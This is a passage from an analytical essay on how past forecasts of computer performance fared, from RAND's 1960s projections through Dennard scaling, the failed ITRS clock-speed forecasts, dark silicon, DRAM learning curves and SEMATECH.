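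For speed and cost, Ware repeated the previous decade's improvement factors, although that decade's gains came before integrated circuits had reached most commercial computers. He expected a much faster pace only for size, and he credited it to integrated circuits, whose density he thought would rise from about 3,000 circuit elements per square inch to 200,000 by the early 1970s. Boehm attributed his whole forecast primarily to large-scale integration, meaning chips with very many components. His figures match Ware's so closely that he probably also counted from about 1965. If he counted from 1968, his forecast would require speed to more than double every year.

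Ware forecast a machine 200 times as fast as the old one, with each operation 300 times cheaper. Such a machine would cost about two-thirds as much per hour, so he was in effect forecasting what a roughly constant budget would buy. His 300-fold gain is close to the 360-fold gain that Knight's 80 per cent a year implies. If Knight's split is right, about half of that gain (on a log scale) depended on economies of scale, which better circuits would not guarantee.

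Others at RAND studied how machines could gain speed from the way they organised their work. Graham (1970), in *The Impact of Future Developments in Computer Technology*, compared two such designs. In the ILLIAC IV, one control unit directed many identical arithmetic units. The STAR, a pipeline machine, began fetching a second set of numbers before it had returned the first result to memory. Turn (1974), in *Computers in the 1980s*, combined the two kinds of technical driver, circuits and machine design. He projected the speed, power consumption, cost and size of circuits from 1975 to 1990, then calculated how fast machines of several designs could run with them.

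*Computer Systems Technology Forecast* (Turn 1975) predicted that processors and memories in the 1980s would perform at least ten times better, with similar gains in size, weight, reliability and cost. In the same year, Moore predicted that component counts would double more slowly. Turn attributed the expected gains to steady improvement in making large integrated circuits, driven by competitive commercial markets. Aerospace and military users, no longer the main customers, needed extremely reliable, rugged chips but bought too few to pay for their development, so Turn argued that the agencies using them would have to support it.

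### The forecasts against the machines of the 1980s

Ware had expected machines to perform about a billion operations a second by the mid-1970s. The trade magazine Computer Design (1984) described a 32-bit microprocessor that sustained 2 to 3 million instructions a second, several hundred times fewer. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, a billion floating-point operations a second cost about $43 million in 1984 on a Cray supercomputer. These measures of speed are not identical, but machines seem to have reached the speed Ware expected about ten years late, and at a price few customers could pay.

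The cost forecasts were also too optimistic. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reports an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. That is about 60-fold in a decade, compared with RAND's forecast of 300- to 500-fold, and growth was slower than average in the 1970s and 1980s. *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* reports that early price studies found annual declines of 15 to 30 per cent, or 5- to 35-fold a decade. Sharpe's 25 per cent falls within that range. Turn's forecast of a tenfold gain was much safer, since at the average rate it would take less than six years.

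Ware thought that magnetic core, a grid of tiny magnetic rings that each store one bit, might well remain the main storage technology, but semiconductor chips soon replaced it. His example of a large core store held 16 million bits, and 256 of Intel's new 64-kilobit chips could hold as much by 1979.

In *Talking Back to the Machine*, edited by Denning, Gordon Bell, who ran research and development at the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, recalls a forecasting error similar to Ware's. In 1969 a panel of experts forecasting for the US Navy assumed that the industry would still be making cores at the end of the 1970s, and semiconductor memory took them by surprise. In *Technology Push*, Bell (1978) attributed the replacement of core memory to the larger development effort that went into semiconductors.

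### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts grade the forecasts, and reported the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication correct, but 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields.

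Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, puts the overall share of successful forecasts at about 45 per cent. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, and even their best field fell short of that. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to know how obvious the successful forecasts were then.

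Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable than other fields. The wording of the successful forecasts suggests that it had. The four with the best grades included "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Both would come true if hardware kept getting cheaper, whatever the reason. The Navy's panel, forecasting computing two years later, had to be specific about products and dates, and Bell found most of its predictions inaccurate.

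Detailed knowledge of the causes could even mislead forecasters. In a 1972 talk, Bell predicted that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off. He later explained that, as an engineer, he could not see past the next two generations of products, each of which took about three years. But in the same talk he reasoned well from another cause, falling costs, which he expected to produce a new class of computer every decade, with cheaper machines displacing the old ones.

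So Kahn and Wiener's score is evidence of a steady trend more than of an understanding of what drove it.

### How small machines became the cheap ones

The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, shifted the source of economies of scale from building larger machines to making more chips of the same design. The Shape of Code recounts that by the early 1990s microprocessors had wiped out the older mainframe and minicomputer designs by offering more computing for the money.

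Economists and computer scientists argued over Grosch's law during this period. Phillip Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law still seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power, but not across these groups. For an invented example, suppose a $20,000 microcomputer has four times the power of a $10,000 one, and a $2 million mainframe has four times the power of a $1 million one. Each pair obeys the law because doubling the price quadruples the power. But if the cheaper mainframe has only 50 times the power of the cheaper microcomputer at 100 times the price, it gives half as much power per dollar.

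*Comments on “Grosch’s law re-revisited”* (1986) found different slopes for different classes of computer, and no longer found support for the law among minicomputers. Haim Mendelson went further in *Economies of scale in computing* (1987), concluding that computing had constant returns to scale. Twice the money then buys twice the power, so hardware prices give an organisation no reason to put all its work on one large machine. A letter in *ACM forum* objected that Mendelson had started from a model with constant returns, which made his conclusion a tautology. That is a serious objection to his test, but it does not affect the differences Ein-Dor found between classes.

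Grosch defended his law in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*. He argued that a $5,000 desktop machine runs out of numbers to process in less than a second unless its owner adds disks, memory, printers and software, and by then it is no longer cheap. He had a point about measurement, since Mendelson's result was about the cost of processor speed, while Knight had allowed for memory and input and output time. But Grosch gave no prices to show that full systems still followed a square law. According to The Shape of Code, public data on mainframes and minicomputers after Knight's period are too sparse to settle whether the economies of scale lasted.

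With constant returns to scale, Knight's 25 per cent annual fall in cost would have given a fixed budget only about 19 times as much power after ten years, compared with 360 times under Grosch's law. The disappearing advantage of size may therefore partly explain why RAND's forecasts were too high, even though integrated circuits improved roughly as its forecasters hoped.

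## Dennard's scaling rules and the clock-speed forecasts that failed

RAND's forecasters assumed that better circuits would make computers faster as well as smaller, but they had no rule connecting speed to size. Moore's 1975 analysis covered only how many components fit on a chip. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM had already published the missing rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), where they worked out how shrinking a transistor changes its speed and power.

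### What shrinking does to a transistor

A MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips, is a switch that controls the flow of current through a silicon channel from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. When the voltage on the gate passes a threshold, the channel conducts.

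Shortening only the channel lets the drain influence the region that the gate should control, so the transistor turns on too easily. Dennard and colleagues avoided this by dividing every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and the voltages by the same factor, k. They multiplied the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, by k.

The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by a factor of k, so the field stays the same and electrons move as fast as before. The thinner insulator lets each volt on the gate attract k times as much charge, which offsets the lower voltage and keeps the charge per unit of gate area the same. The channel is k times narrower, so the current falls by a factor of k.

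Capacitance is the charge a circuit must move for each volt of change. It is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by a factor of k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. A circuit's delay is the time its current needs to move that charge, and the other results follow from these relationships. The last column uses k = 1.4, roughly the scaling in one manufacturing generation.

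| Quantity | How to calculate it | Multiply by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circuit | length × width | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Delay | voltage × capacitance ÷ current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | voltage × current | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | power ÷ area | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching | power × delay | 1/k³ | 0.36 |

Suppose a hypothetical chip has 100 million transistors, runs at 1 GHz (a billion clock cycles a second) and uses 50 watts. After one such step, a chip of the same area holds 196 million transistors, runs at 1.4 GHz and still uses 50 watts. It can do about 2.7 times as much switching per second.

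Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors at two sizes, the smaller scaled down by k = 5, which shortened the channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. When they plotted the small transistor's voltages and currents at five times their size, the curves nearly matched those of the large one. The threshold voltage also fell by a factor of five. Electrons were about 10 per cent less mobile in the more heavily doped silicon, a small departure from the theory.

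Dennard and his colleagues found that wires do not follow the same scaling rules as transistors. If a wire's length, width and thickness all shrink by a factor of k, its resistance rises by a factor of k, and a signal takes as long to cross it as before. Faster transistors would therefore do little to speed up signals that travel long connections across a chip.

### One cause with three benefits

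Moore had counted finer lines as a source of density only. Under Dennard's rules, they also made transistors faster and cut the energy each one used. On a log scale, density accounts for two-thirds of the 2.7-fold gain in switching in the example and speed for one-third, but both come from the same shrink. A forecaster could therefore reasonably treat miniaturisation as the single driver of all these gains. Critchlow's *MOSFET Scaling*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1974 paper, calls scaling "the Driver of VLSI Technology" in its subtitle (VLSI refers to chips with very many transistors).

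Dennard scaling also gave firms a reason to pay for new manufacturing processes. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) argues that getting more, faster and more efficient transistors from each new process justified its enormous development cost. If two of those benefits disappeared, chipmakers might have less reason to pursue the third.

*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) points out that the industry never followed Dennard's rules exactly, and that clock speeds rose faster than the rules implied. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the design group of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's joint plan, explained why in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002). Clock speeds had doubled with each generation. Faster transistors gave a factor of 1.4, and designers got another 1.4 by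 reducing the number of logic steps in each clock cycle. On a log scale, only half the rise in clock speed came from faster transistors.

Firms also gained some speed by using more power. Kahng noted that they were multiplying voltage by about 0.85 per generation, where Dennard's rules called for 0.7. Switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. With k = 1.4 and a clock 1.4 times as fast, a voltage factor of 0.85 raises power per unit area by about 42 per cent per generation. If the clock speed doubles instead, power per unit area also doubles.

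### Why the voltage could not keep falling

A transistor still leaks a little current when its gate voltage is below the threshold. This leakage falls tenfold each time the gate voltage drops by a fixed step. The step depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, and at room temperature it can't be less than about 60 millivolts.

Suppose the current falls tenfold with each 80-millivolt step below the threshold. A transistor with a threshold of 0.4 volts has five such steps between its threshold and zero, so its leakage when off is 100,000 times smaller than its current at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 volts, the reduction is only about 300-fold, so halving the threshold raises leakage more than 300 times.

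Dennard and colleagues saw this in 1974, when they wrote that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired". They worried mainly about memory chips, which lose their data if charge leaks away. Cooling the chip in proportion to its shrinkage would shrink the step as well, but with k = 5 that means going from room temperature to about −213 °C. Cooling would also change how freely electrons move and so upset the rule for current. The problem was small at first because their conventional transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts, so designers could lower it a long way before leakage mattered.

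Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold avoids the leakage but slows the transistor. In the 1974 paper's formula, current rises with the square of the difference between gate voltage and threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, cutting the supply from 1.2 volts to 0.9 reduces the current by 61 per cent, and a circuit of the same size takes almost twice as long to switch.

The 2001 roadmap planned large cuts in threshold voltage despite a steep rise in leakage. In Kahng's figures for high-performance chips, the threshold would fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007 and 0.003 in 2016, while leakage would rise 100-fold by 2007 and 1,000-fold by 2016. In 2001 a transistor that was off passed about one part in 90,000 of the current it carried when on. By 2016 it would pass one part in 150, and a chip has a vast number of transistors that are off. Kahng warned that leakage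 would cause serious power problems, especially from 2007. He listed remedies including better gate insulators, switching off idle parts of a chip, and using the fast, leaky transistors only where needed.

Those remedies helped, but supply voltages did not fall to the planned 0.4 volts. Suppose k is 1.4 and the voltage and clock speed stay fixed. Each transistor's power falls by a factor of 1.4 because its capacitance shrinks, but its area falls by about half, so heat per unit area rises by 40 per cent. If the clock speed also rises by a factor of 1.4, heat per unit area almost doubles.

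### Forecasts of 10 and 50 gigahertz

The planners went on projecting rapid growth in clock speed. Kahng had warned that designers could not keep cutting the number of logic steps per cycle. He thought the practical minimum cycle for a processor core was about 14 to 16 times the delay of a basic circuit, so clock speed would stop doubling with each generation. The planners still expected transistors to get faster by about 17 per cent a year, their historical rate.

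That rate would multiply clock speed by about 10.5 over 15 years. The 2001 edition projected a 17-fold rise, from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 28.8 GHz in 2016, so faster transistors would account for about 83 per cent of that rise on a log scale.

ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) tied the highest clock speed directly to transistor performance, and its projections were even higher. The next table compares both editions with chips of the time.

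| Year | 2001 edition, GHz | 2003 edition, GHz | Chip on sale, GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 (Intel Pentium 4) |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 (IBM Power6) |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 3 to 5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 3.4 (Intel E7-8890, peak) |

The forecasts for 2004 were nearly right, so they looked sound just as the trend ended. The forecasts for 2016 were too high by a factor of eight or more, and even the few chips that ran at 5 GHz or slightly above were far below them. The 2003 edition forecast 53 GHz for 2018. Ten years after that edition, the planners had cut the growth they expected to about 4 per cent a year.

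Kahng also showed a scenario "without innovation", in which clock speed would double only every six years after 2005, implying about 4.8 GHz in 2008 and 12 GHz in 2016. Even this pessimistic scenario was too high, because it also assumed that smaller transistors would keep making clocks faster.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, included the industry's projection in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book arguing that information technology improves exponentially. According to the source note for his chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the data for 1976 to 1999 come from price studies and the data for 2001 to 2016 from the 2002 update of the roadmap. According to Kahng, the updates in even years made only smaller changes, so Kurzweil's figures were probably close to the 2001 column above. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI, reports in *Exponential and non-exponential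 trends in information technology* that clock speed grew substantially less than the line on Kurzweil's chart.

Kurzweil was relying on the best-informed people in the industry, but the roadmap was only partly a forecast. Kahng listed "requirement" against "prediction" among the tensions in producing it. The planners used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. A chart that extends measured speeds with such requirements makes engineering problems look like a continuing trend.

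Most of the argument in Kurzweil's book, however, concerns price-performance, which depends only partly on clock speed. MIRI found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially after clock speeds had stalled, though it warned that power limits might slow that growth. A forecaster who had extended the price-performance curve would have done better over these years than one who forecast its components separately and got clock speed wrong.

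### What the National Research Council concluded

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) used standard test programs to measure how fast computers ran a single stream of instructions. Until about 2004 that speed grew by more than 50 per cent a year, and afterwards it grew much more slowly. Clock speeds stalled, though IBM's 4.7 GHz Power6 looked like an exception. Chip power also levelled off after rising exponentially for years.

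The council put the blame mainly on power, partly because chips already used so much electricity that using more was of questionable value to the buyer. Under Dennard's rules, power density stayed constant as transistors shrank, so forecasters could leave power out. Once that no longer held, power determined how much of the gain from smaller transistors reached the user.

Transistor counts continued to rise, and makers used the extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors on the same chip. Several slow cores can do more work per watt than one fast core. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two and reduces both voltage and clock speed by 20 per cent. Each new core uses 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the original core's power, so the pair uses about as much power as the original and does up to 1.6 times the work.

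The gain from adding cores depends on software that can split its work, a limit that Denning and Lewis stressed. With 64 cores, a program that must run 1 per cent of its work in sequence speeds up only about 39 times. The council noted that pessimists doubted programmers would manage to split the work, and that programs with many parallel streams had not yet been broadly successful. Manufacturing had driven improvement and helped every program without anyone rewriting it, but programmers now had to supply some of the improvement.

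### Dark silicon

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked how much speed the new approach could deliver. MIRI's 2013 interview with the lead author, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, defines dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits. In the simplest version of the argument, which uses the fixed-voltage case above, if each generation multiplies heat per unit area at full use by 1.4, a chip with a fixed power budget can run only 71 per cent of its area after one generation and 51 per cent after two.

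The study's model is less crude. Its first part projects how transistors will change over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres, using either the roadmap's 2010 figures or more conservative ones from Shekhar Borkar of Intel. The second uses data on 152 real processors to find the least area and power a core needs for a given speed. The last puts cores on a chip and estimates how fast they run 12 parallel test programs, for designs that resemble ordinary processors and others that resemble graphics chips.

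The model always limits the chip's cores to 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same as the cores of a four-core Intel processor of the 45-nanometre generation. It adds cores until the power or area runs out or more cores stop helping, and any area left over is counted as dark.

| | Roadmap's figures | Conservative figures |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the 8 nm generation | 2024 | 2018 |
| Change in clock speed from 45 nm | 3.9 times | 1.3 times |
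| Average speedup, best design | 7.9 times | 3.7 times |
| Speedup per year | 16% | 14% |

With the roadmap's figures, 21 per cent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Doubling performance with each of the five generations would have given a 32-fold speedup, but the model gives 7.9-fold, or about three doublings. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues call this a "nearly 24-fold gap", but they got that number by subtracting 7.9 from 32, and the ratio is about four. The conservative figures give slightly under two doublings.

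Software that cannot use all the cores also contributes to the dark area. When the researchers raised the power budget to as much as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold, because they could not use the extra cores. When the researchers made the programs 99 per cent parallel and kept the budget at 125 watts, most gained about 15-fold. The headline percentages therefore reflect limits in both physics and software, while the definition in the interview covers only the physics.

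### The projections against later chips

The conservative figures predicted clock speed far better. One of the study's sample processors ran at 3.06 GHz. At 8 nanometres, it would have reached 11.8 GHz under the roadmap's scaling factor and 4.1 GHz under the conservative one, which is about where ordinary chips ended up. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had said they thought the roadmap much too optimistic, so their headline figure of 7.9-fold rested on assumptions they did not believe.

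They also warned that if adding cores stopped being the main source of gains in 2014, the multicore era would have lasted only nine years. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) dated that era to 2005–2017, three years longer. He too thought that the end of Dennard scaling would end the growth in core counts, and that a chip using all its transistors would have to leave some cores switched off.

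His example was the E7-8890, Intel's largest multicore chip on a 14-nanometre process. Intel specifies 24 cores, a 2.2 GHz base clock and a 3.4 GHz peak. The chip can run all its cores at once, but only at about two-thirds of the speed a single core can reach. The power limit has made the silicon more "dim" (slowed down) than "dark" (switched off), so measuring only the switched-off area would miss its effect.

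The projection for graphics chips has proved the least accurate. The model projected only a 2.7-fold speedup for such designs by 8 nanometres, on general-purpose programs at a fixed 125 watts. On Rahman's figures, leading AI chips gain about 40 per cent more speed per watt each year, compared with the study's 14 to 16 per cent a year at constant power. The comparison is loose, since AI chips use narrower number formats and do much more uniform work. But there was a hint of such gains in the study's test of ray tracing, a graphics task, where the model's chosen design had 4,864 cores at 8 nanometres and left only 8 per cent of the chip dark. The study's broader conclusion, that progress would require designs quite unlike the processors of 2011, fits later developments better than its number for graphics chips.

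The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls Dennard's rules necessary but not sufficient for Moore's law to last for decades, because a device with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. That is right if the law means more transistors all running at full speed, but too strong for Moore's own measure, the component count. The count kept rising after 2004 because makers limited heat by holding clock speeds down and leaving some circuits idle.

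## Memory chips: competition, production experience and industry planning

Dennard's rules show what chipmakers gained by shrinking transistors, but they don't explain why the industry shrank them on such a regular schedule. The usual explanations are growing demand, price competition, manufacturing experience and joint planning. Memory chips are the best place to test these explanations because, from the mid-1970s to the 1990s, many firms sold nearly identical chips and market researchers recorded sales and prices.

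### Why memory led the way

A DRAM chip consists mostly of one small circuit, the memory cell, repeated once for every bit. A 64-kilobit (64K) chip has 65,536 cells, so making the cell smaller improved nearly the whole chip. Microprocessors have many specialised parts that need a large area, and in Mollick's history of Moore's law, they led the industry towards larger dies. Memory makers could borrow wafer-manufacturing techniques from processor firms and concentrate on ever finer lines.

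Demand for memory seemed almost unlimited. Every two or three years makers brought out a new generation of chips with four times the capacity of the last, and many customers upgraded each time. Chips from different makers did the same job, so buyers chose mainly on price.

### The race for the 64K generation

Mollick argues that competition from Japan made the pace of Moore's law steady. Until the late 1970s, American firms dominated the industry. They used at least 11 different circuit families, and few made compatible products. If the few firms able to make a new chip all ran into trouble, the whole generation arrived late. Then almost every important product moved to MOS circuits and similar manufacturing methods, which made it easier for outsiders to enter.

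Japanese firms were the first to take advantage. In 1974 the president of Japan's national telephone company thought the country was three years behind the United States. From 1976 to 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi into a joint research programme. By Mollick's figures the government paid a quarter of a billion dollars, or 40 per cent of the cost, for a total of about $600 million. According to the Computer History Museum's *Scaling of IC Process Design Rules Quantified*, the programme combined Dennard's idea of scaling with Japanese strengths in optics and very clean manufacturing.

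For the 64K chip, American firms tried to build in techniques they would need for the next generation, 256K, and ran into unexpected problems. Japanese firms improved their 16K designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments caught up only by redesigning their chips at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

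Being late was a disadvantage because costs fell with volume. The first firm to sell a new chip could expand output while prices were still high, which lowered its costs. Latecomers started with high costs just as prices were collapsing. A firm that tried to move too fast could also lose, as the Americans did. In Mollick's view, these risks kept all firms close to the same schedule, because firms in another country would take advantage of any delay.

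Mollick estimated that transistor density in memory chips doubled every 26 months. He fitted a curve to 43 chips from five generations, and it accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in transistors per square millimetre. He also gave the growth as 31 per cent a year, which roughly matches 26 months only if it compounds continuously. With annual compounding, density would take about 31 months to double. Mollick's figures exclude gains from larger dies, so they can't be compared directly with the 21-month doubling in components per chip that Moore's trends imply.

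Line widths were already shrinking steadily in the 1960s, when American firms had little foreign competition. The trend continued almost unchanged for twenty years after 1975, while Japanese firms entered and took most of the memory market. If foreign competition had set the pace, the trend should have changed around 1980.

But Mollick claims only that American firms might have fallen behind an existing pace without Japanese competition. Suppose a generation with four times the capacity normally takes four years to arrive, so that capacity doubles every 24 months. A two-year delay would stretch the doubling time to 36 months for that generation. But if later generations again took four years each, they would all arrive two years late, and the long-run rate wouldn't change. Competition could have set that rate only if American firms would have slipped repeatedly without it.

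Nobody can check whether they would have, because all the makers sold into one world market and there was no second memory industry without Japanese firms to compare it with. In Mollick's data, processor speed rose at about the same 30 per cent a year in a market that American firms led, but memory chips were driving the move to finer lines, which processors also used. Mollick's account also contains a rival explanation, that once the industry had settled on one kind of circuit and one set of methods, progress might have become steadier whoever was competing.

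Competition probably kept the 64K generation on time, but it explains much less well why the industry was already moving at about that speed.

### What firms learned by making chips

The race Mollick describes depends on costs falling as a firm makes more chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how fast those costs fell and whether rivals also benefited. Most of the learning shows up as better yield. Early in a chip's life as many as 90 per cent of the dies can be faulty, but with practice that can drop below 10 per cent, so the same wafers give nine times as many good chips.

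The study covered seven generations of DRAM, from 4K to 16M, and 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, the cost of making one more chip, less the future savings from what the firm learns by making it, equals:

price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 is an estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price. A firm with the whole market would have costs equal to 44 per cent of the price, and a firm with 5 per cent of the market would have costs equal to 97 per cent. If rivals enter and the first firm's share falls to 5 per cent, the price more than halves even if the firm's costs stay the same. Earlier studies used price as a stand-in for cost, so they counted this kind of fall as learning.

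Irwin and Klenow then related cost to experience, which they defined as a firm's own past output plus some fraction of other firms' past output. Costs fell by an average of 20 per cent each time experience doubled. At that rate, a ninefold fall in cost takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in experience. The next table gives the estimates for each generation, before and after they allowed costs to change with time as well.

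| Generation | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Same, allowing for a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K (5-volt version) | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Average | 20% | 18% |

Adding a time trend barely changes the average learning rate, but it makes the estimates for the three newest generations unstable. For 1M chips, the trend accounts for almost all of the effect otherwise attributed to learning. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable average for the group but an unreliable estimate for any one chip.

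Firms also learned from one another. A chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as a chip it made itself, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad. If a firm has made 10 million chips and the other firms together have made 90 million, its experience is equivalent to making about 37 million chips itself, and most of that, about 27 million, comes from the other firms. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to each other, or firms may have traded what they knew.

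Irwin and Klenow found no general difference in learning speed between Japanese and other firms, which weakens the popular account that Japan succeeded by learning faster. Another study had estimated that Japanese yields on 16K chips rose from 2 to 39 per cent between 1978 and 1982, while American yields reached only 26 per cent. In Irwin and Klenow's results, the two groups differed reliably only for 1M chips, where Japanese firms cut costs by 17.7 per cent per doubling of cumulative output and the others by 16.7 per cent. Japanese firms didn't start with lower costs either. Mollick's explanation, that they started earlier on a new generation of chips, is therefore a more plausible reason for their lead.

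But such a lead might not last. Experience with one generation clearly lowered the cost of making the next in only two of seven cases (4K to 16K and 256K to 1M). When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven firms entered and five left.

This also limits how far production experience can explain long-run improvement. If makers start almost afresh with each generation, practice lowers the cost of a chip during its three to five years on the market but helps little with the next one. A 256K chip holds four times as many bits as a 64K chip because of finer lines, larger dies and better cells, however experienced its maker is. Irwin and Klenow similarly conclude that the lack of carry-over between generations weakens the case for learning as a source of economic growth.

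### Experience, scale or time

Mollick's argument requires costs to fall with volume, but he attributes the fall to economies of scale and denies that experience was the reason. If a factory has fixed costs of $100 million a year, those costs come to $10 per chip when it makes 10 million chips a year and $5 per chip when it makes 20 million. When output drops back to 10 million, the fixed cost per chip returns to $10. Savings from experience would remain after output fell, because the engineers would still know what they had learned.

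Some evidence supports this objection. The economist Harald Gruber found no significant learning in DRAM once he included current output and time in his equations. Irwin and Klenow allowed for time but not for current output, so scale could account for part of the 20 per cent they found. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also reports smaller learning effects in DRAM after allowing for firms that make several products at once. The effects it finds are largest early in a chip's life.

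Scale can't account for everything, since a larger factory doesn't by itself make fewer faulty chips. Producing more chips doesn't automatically improve yields either. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes learning to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs. If so, cumulative output is partly a proxy for engineering effort, and a firm that doubled its output without that effort would learn much less.

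Forecasters have turned these ideas into competing rules for predicting cost. To apply Wright's law, they must know how much makers will have produced by the date they are forecasting, while the generalised Moore's law requires only the date itself. Goddard's rule ties cost to annual output, and so represents pure economies of scale.

Nagy and colleagues tested these and other rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, and Wright's law was narrowly the most accurate. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year, forecast the later costs and measured the error, then repeated this for different starting years. The data series ran from 10 to 39 years, and the DRAM series was one of the longest.

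Goddard's rule, which predicts cost from annual output, did worse than the others at short range. Nagy and colleagues infer that cumulative output contains information that annual output lacks, which suggests some learning on top of scale. But Goddard's rule was not far behind, so scale probably matters too. Output rarely fell in their data, which made the test less decisive, because experience and scale predict different costs when output falls.

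Wright's and Moore's rules were hard to separate for a similar reason. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every technology, and Sahal had shown that the two rules then give the same cost trend. Nagy and colleagues checked this by calculating each technology's Wright exponent from its rates of cost decline and production growth. The results closely matched the exponents they measured directly.

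Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when output stops growing. Suppose cost has halved every two years while output has doubled every year. Under Wright's law, cost is then inversely proportional to the square root of cumulative output. If last year's output was 100 units, cumulative output is about 200. If output then stays at 100 units a year, the total triples to 600 after four years. Cost would fall by 42 per cent over those years under Wright's law and by 75 per cent under Moore's law. Someone who thinks demand drives progress should expect the smaller fall, and someone who thinks technology advances regardless should expect the larger one.

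For most forecasts, though, the choice between the rules has mattered little. Errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another. They also grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. From data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

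### SEMATECH

American chipmakers responded to Japan's programme in 1987 by forming SEMATECH, a research consortium that soon had 14 members. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half. Members sent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas, to test new manufacturing equipment. One of the first goals was to cut line widths from 0.80 to 0.25 micrometres, which would raise density about tenfold.

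Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, examined how membership in the Sematech consortium affected firms' research spending. Spending should have risen if members had committed to research that benefits all firms but that none would fund alone. It should have fallen if they were mainly avoiding duplicate work. They compared 71 firms, including six members, from 1970 to 1993 and estimated that membership cut research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. That is about $300 million a year, based on the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion.

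They concluded that members were getting the same research for less money, which firms have good reason to arrange without a subsidy. In the shorter paper *Sematech* (1996), they acknowledged that knowledge leaking between firms may justify government support for manufacturing research.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets. It also reported a fall of 1.04 per cent when the correct figure was about 0.01 per cent. On 1991 sales, that is a fall of $2 million, not $300 million. A version that gave more weight to large firms still showed a fall of about 1.5 per cent. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years, the estimates varied widely with the choice of firms, years and method. They think SEMATECH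 probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but have little confidence in the amount.

They also doubt that a fall in spending would show what kind of research SEMATECH was doing, or that sharing research must reduce spending. Two firms might each need $30 million of groundwork before starting a $10 million project that would earn $35 million. Alone, neither goes ahead, because it would spend $40 million to earn $35 million. If they share the groundwork, each spends $25 million and both projects become worthwhile, so total research spending rises from nothing to $50 million.

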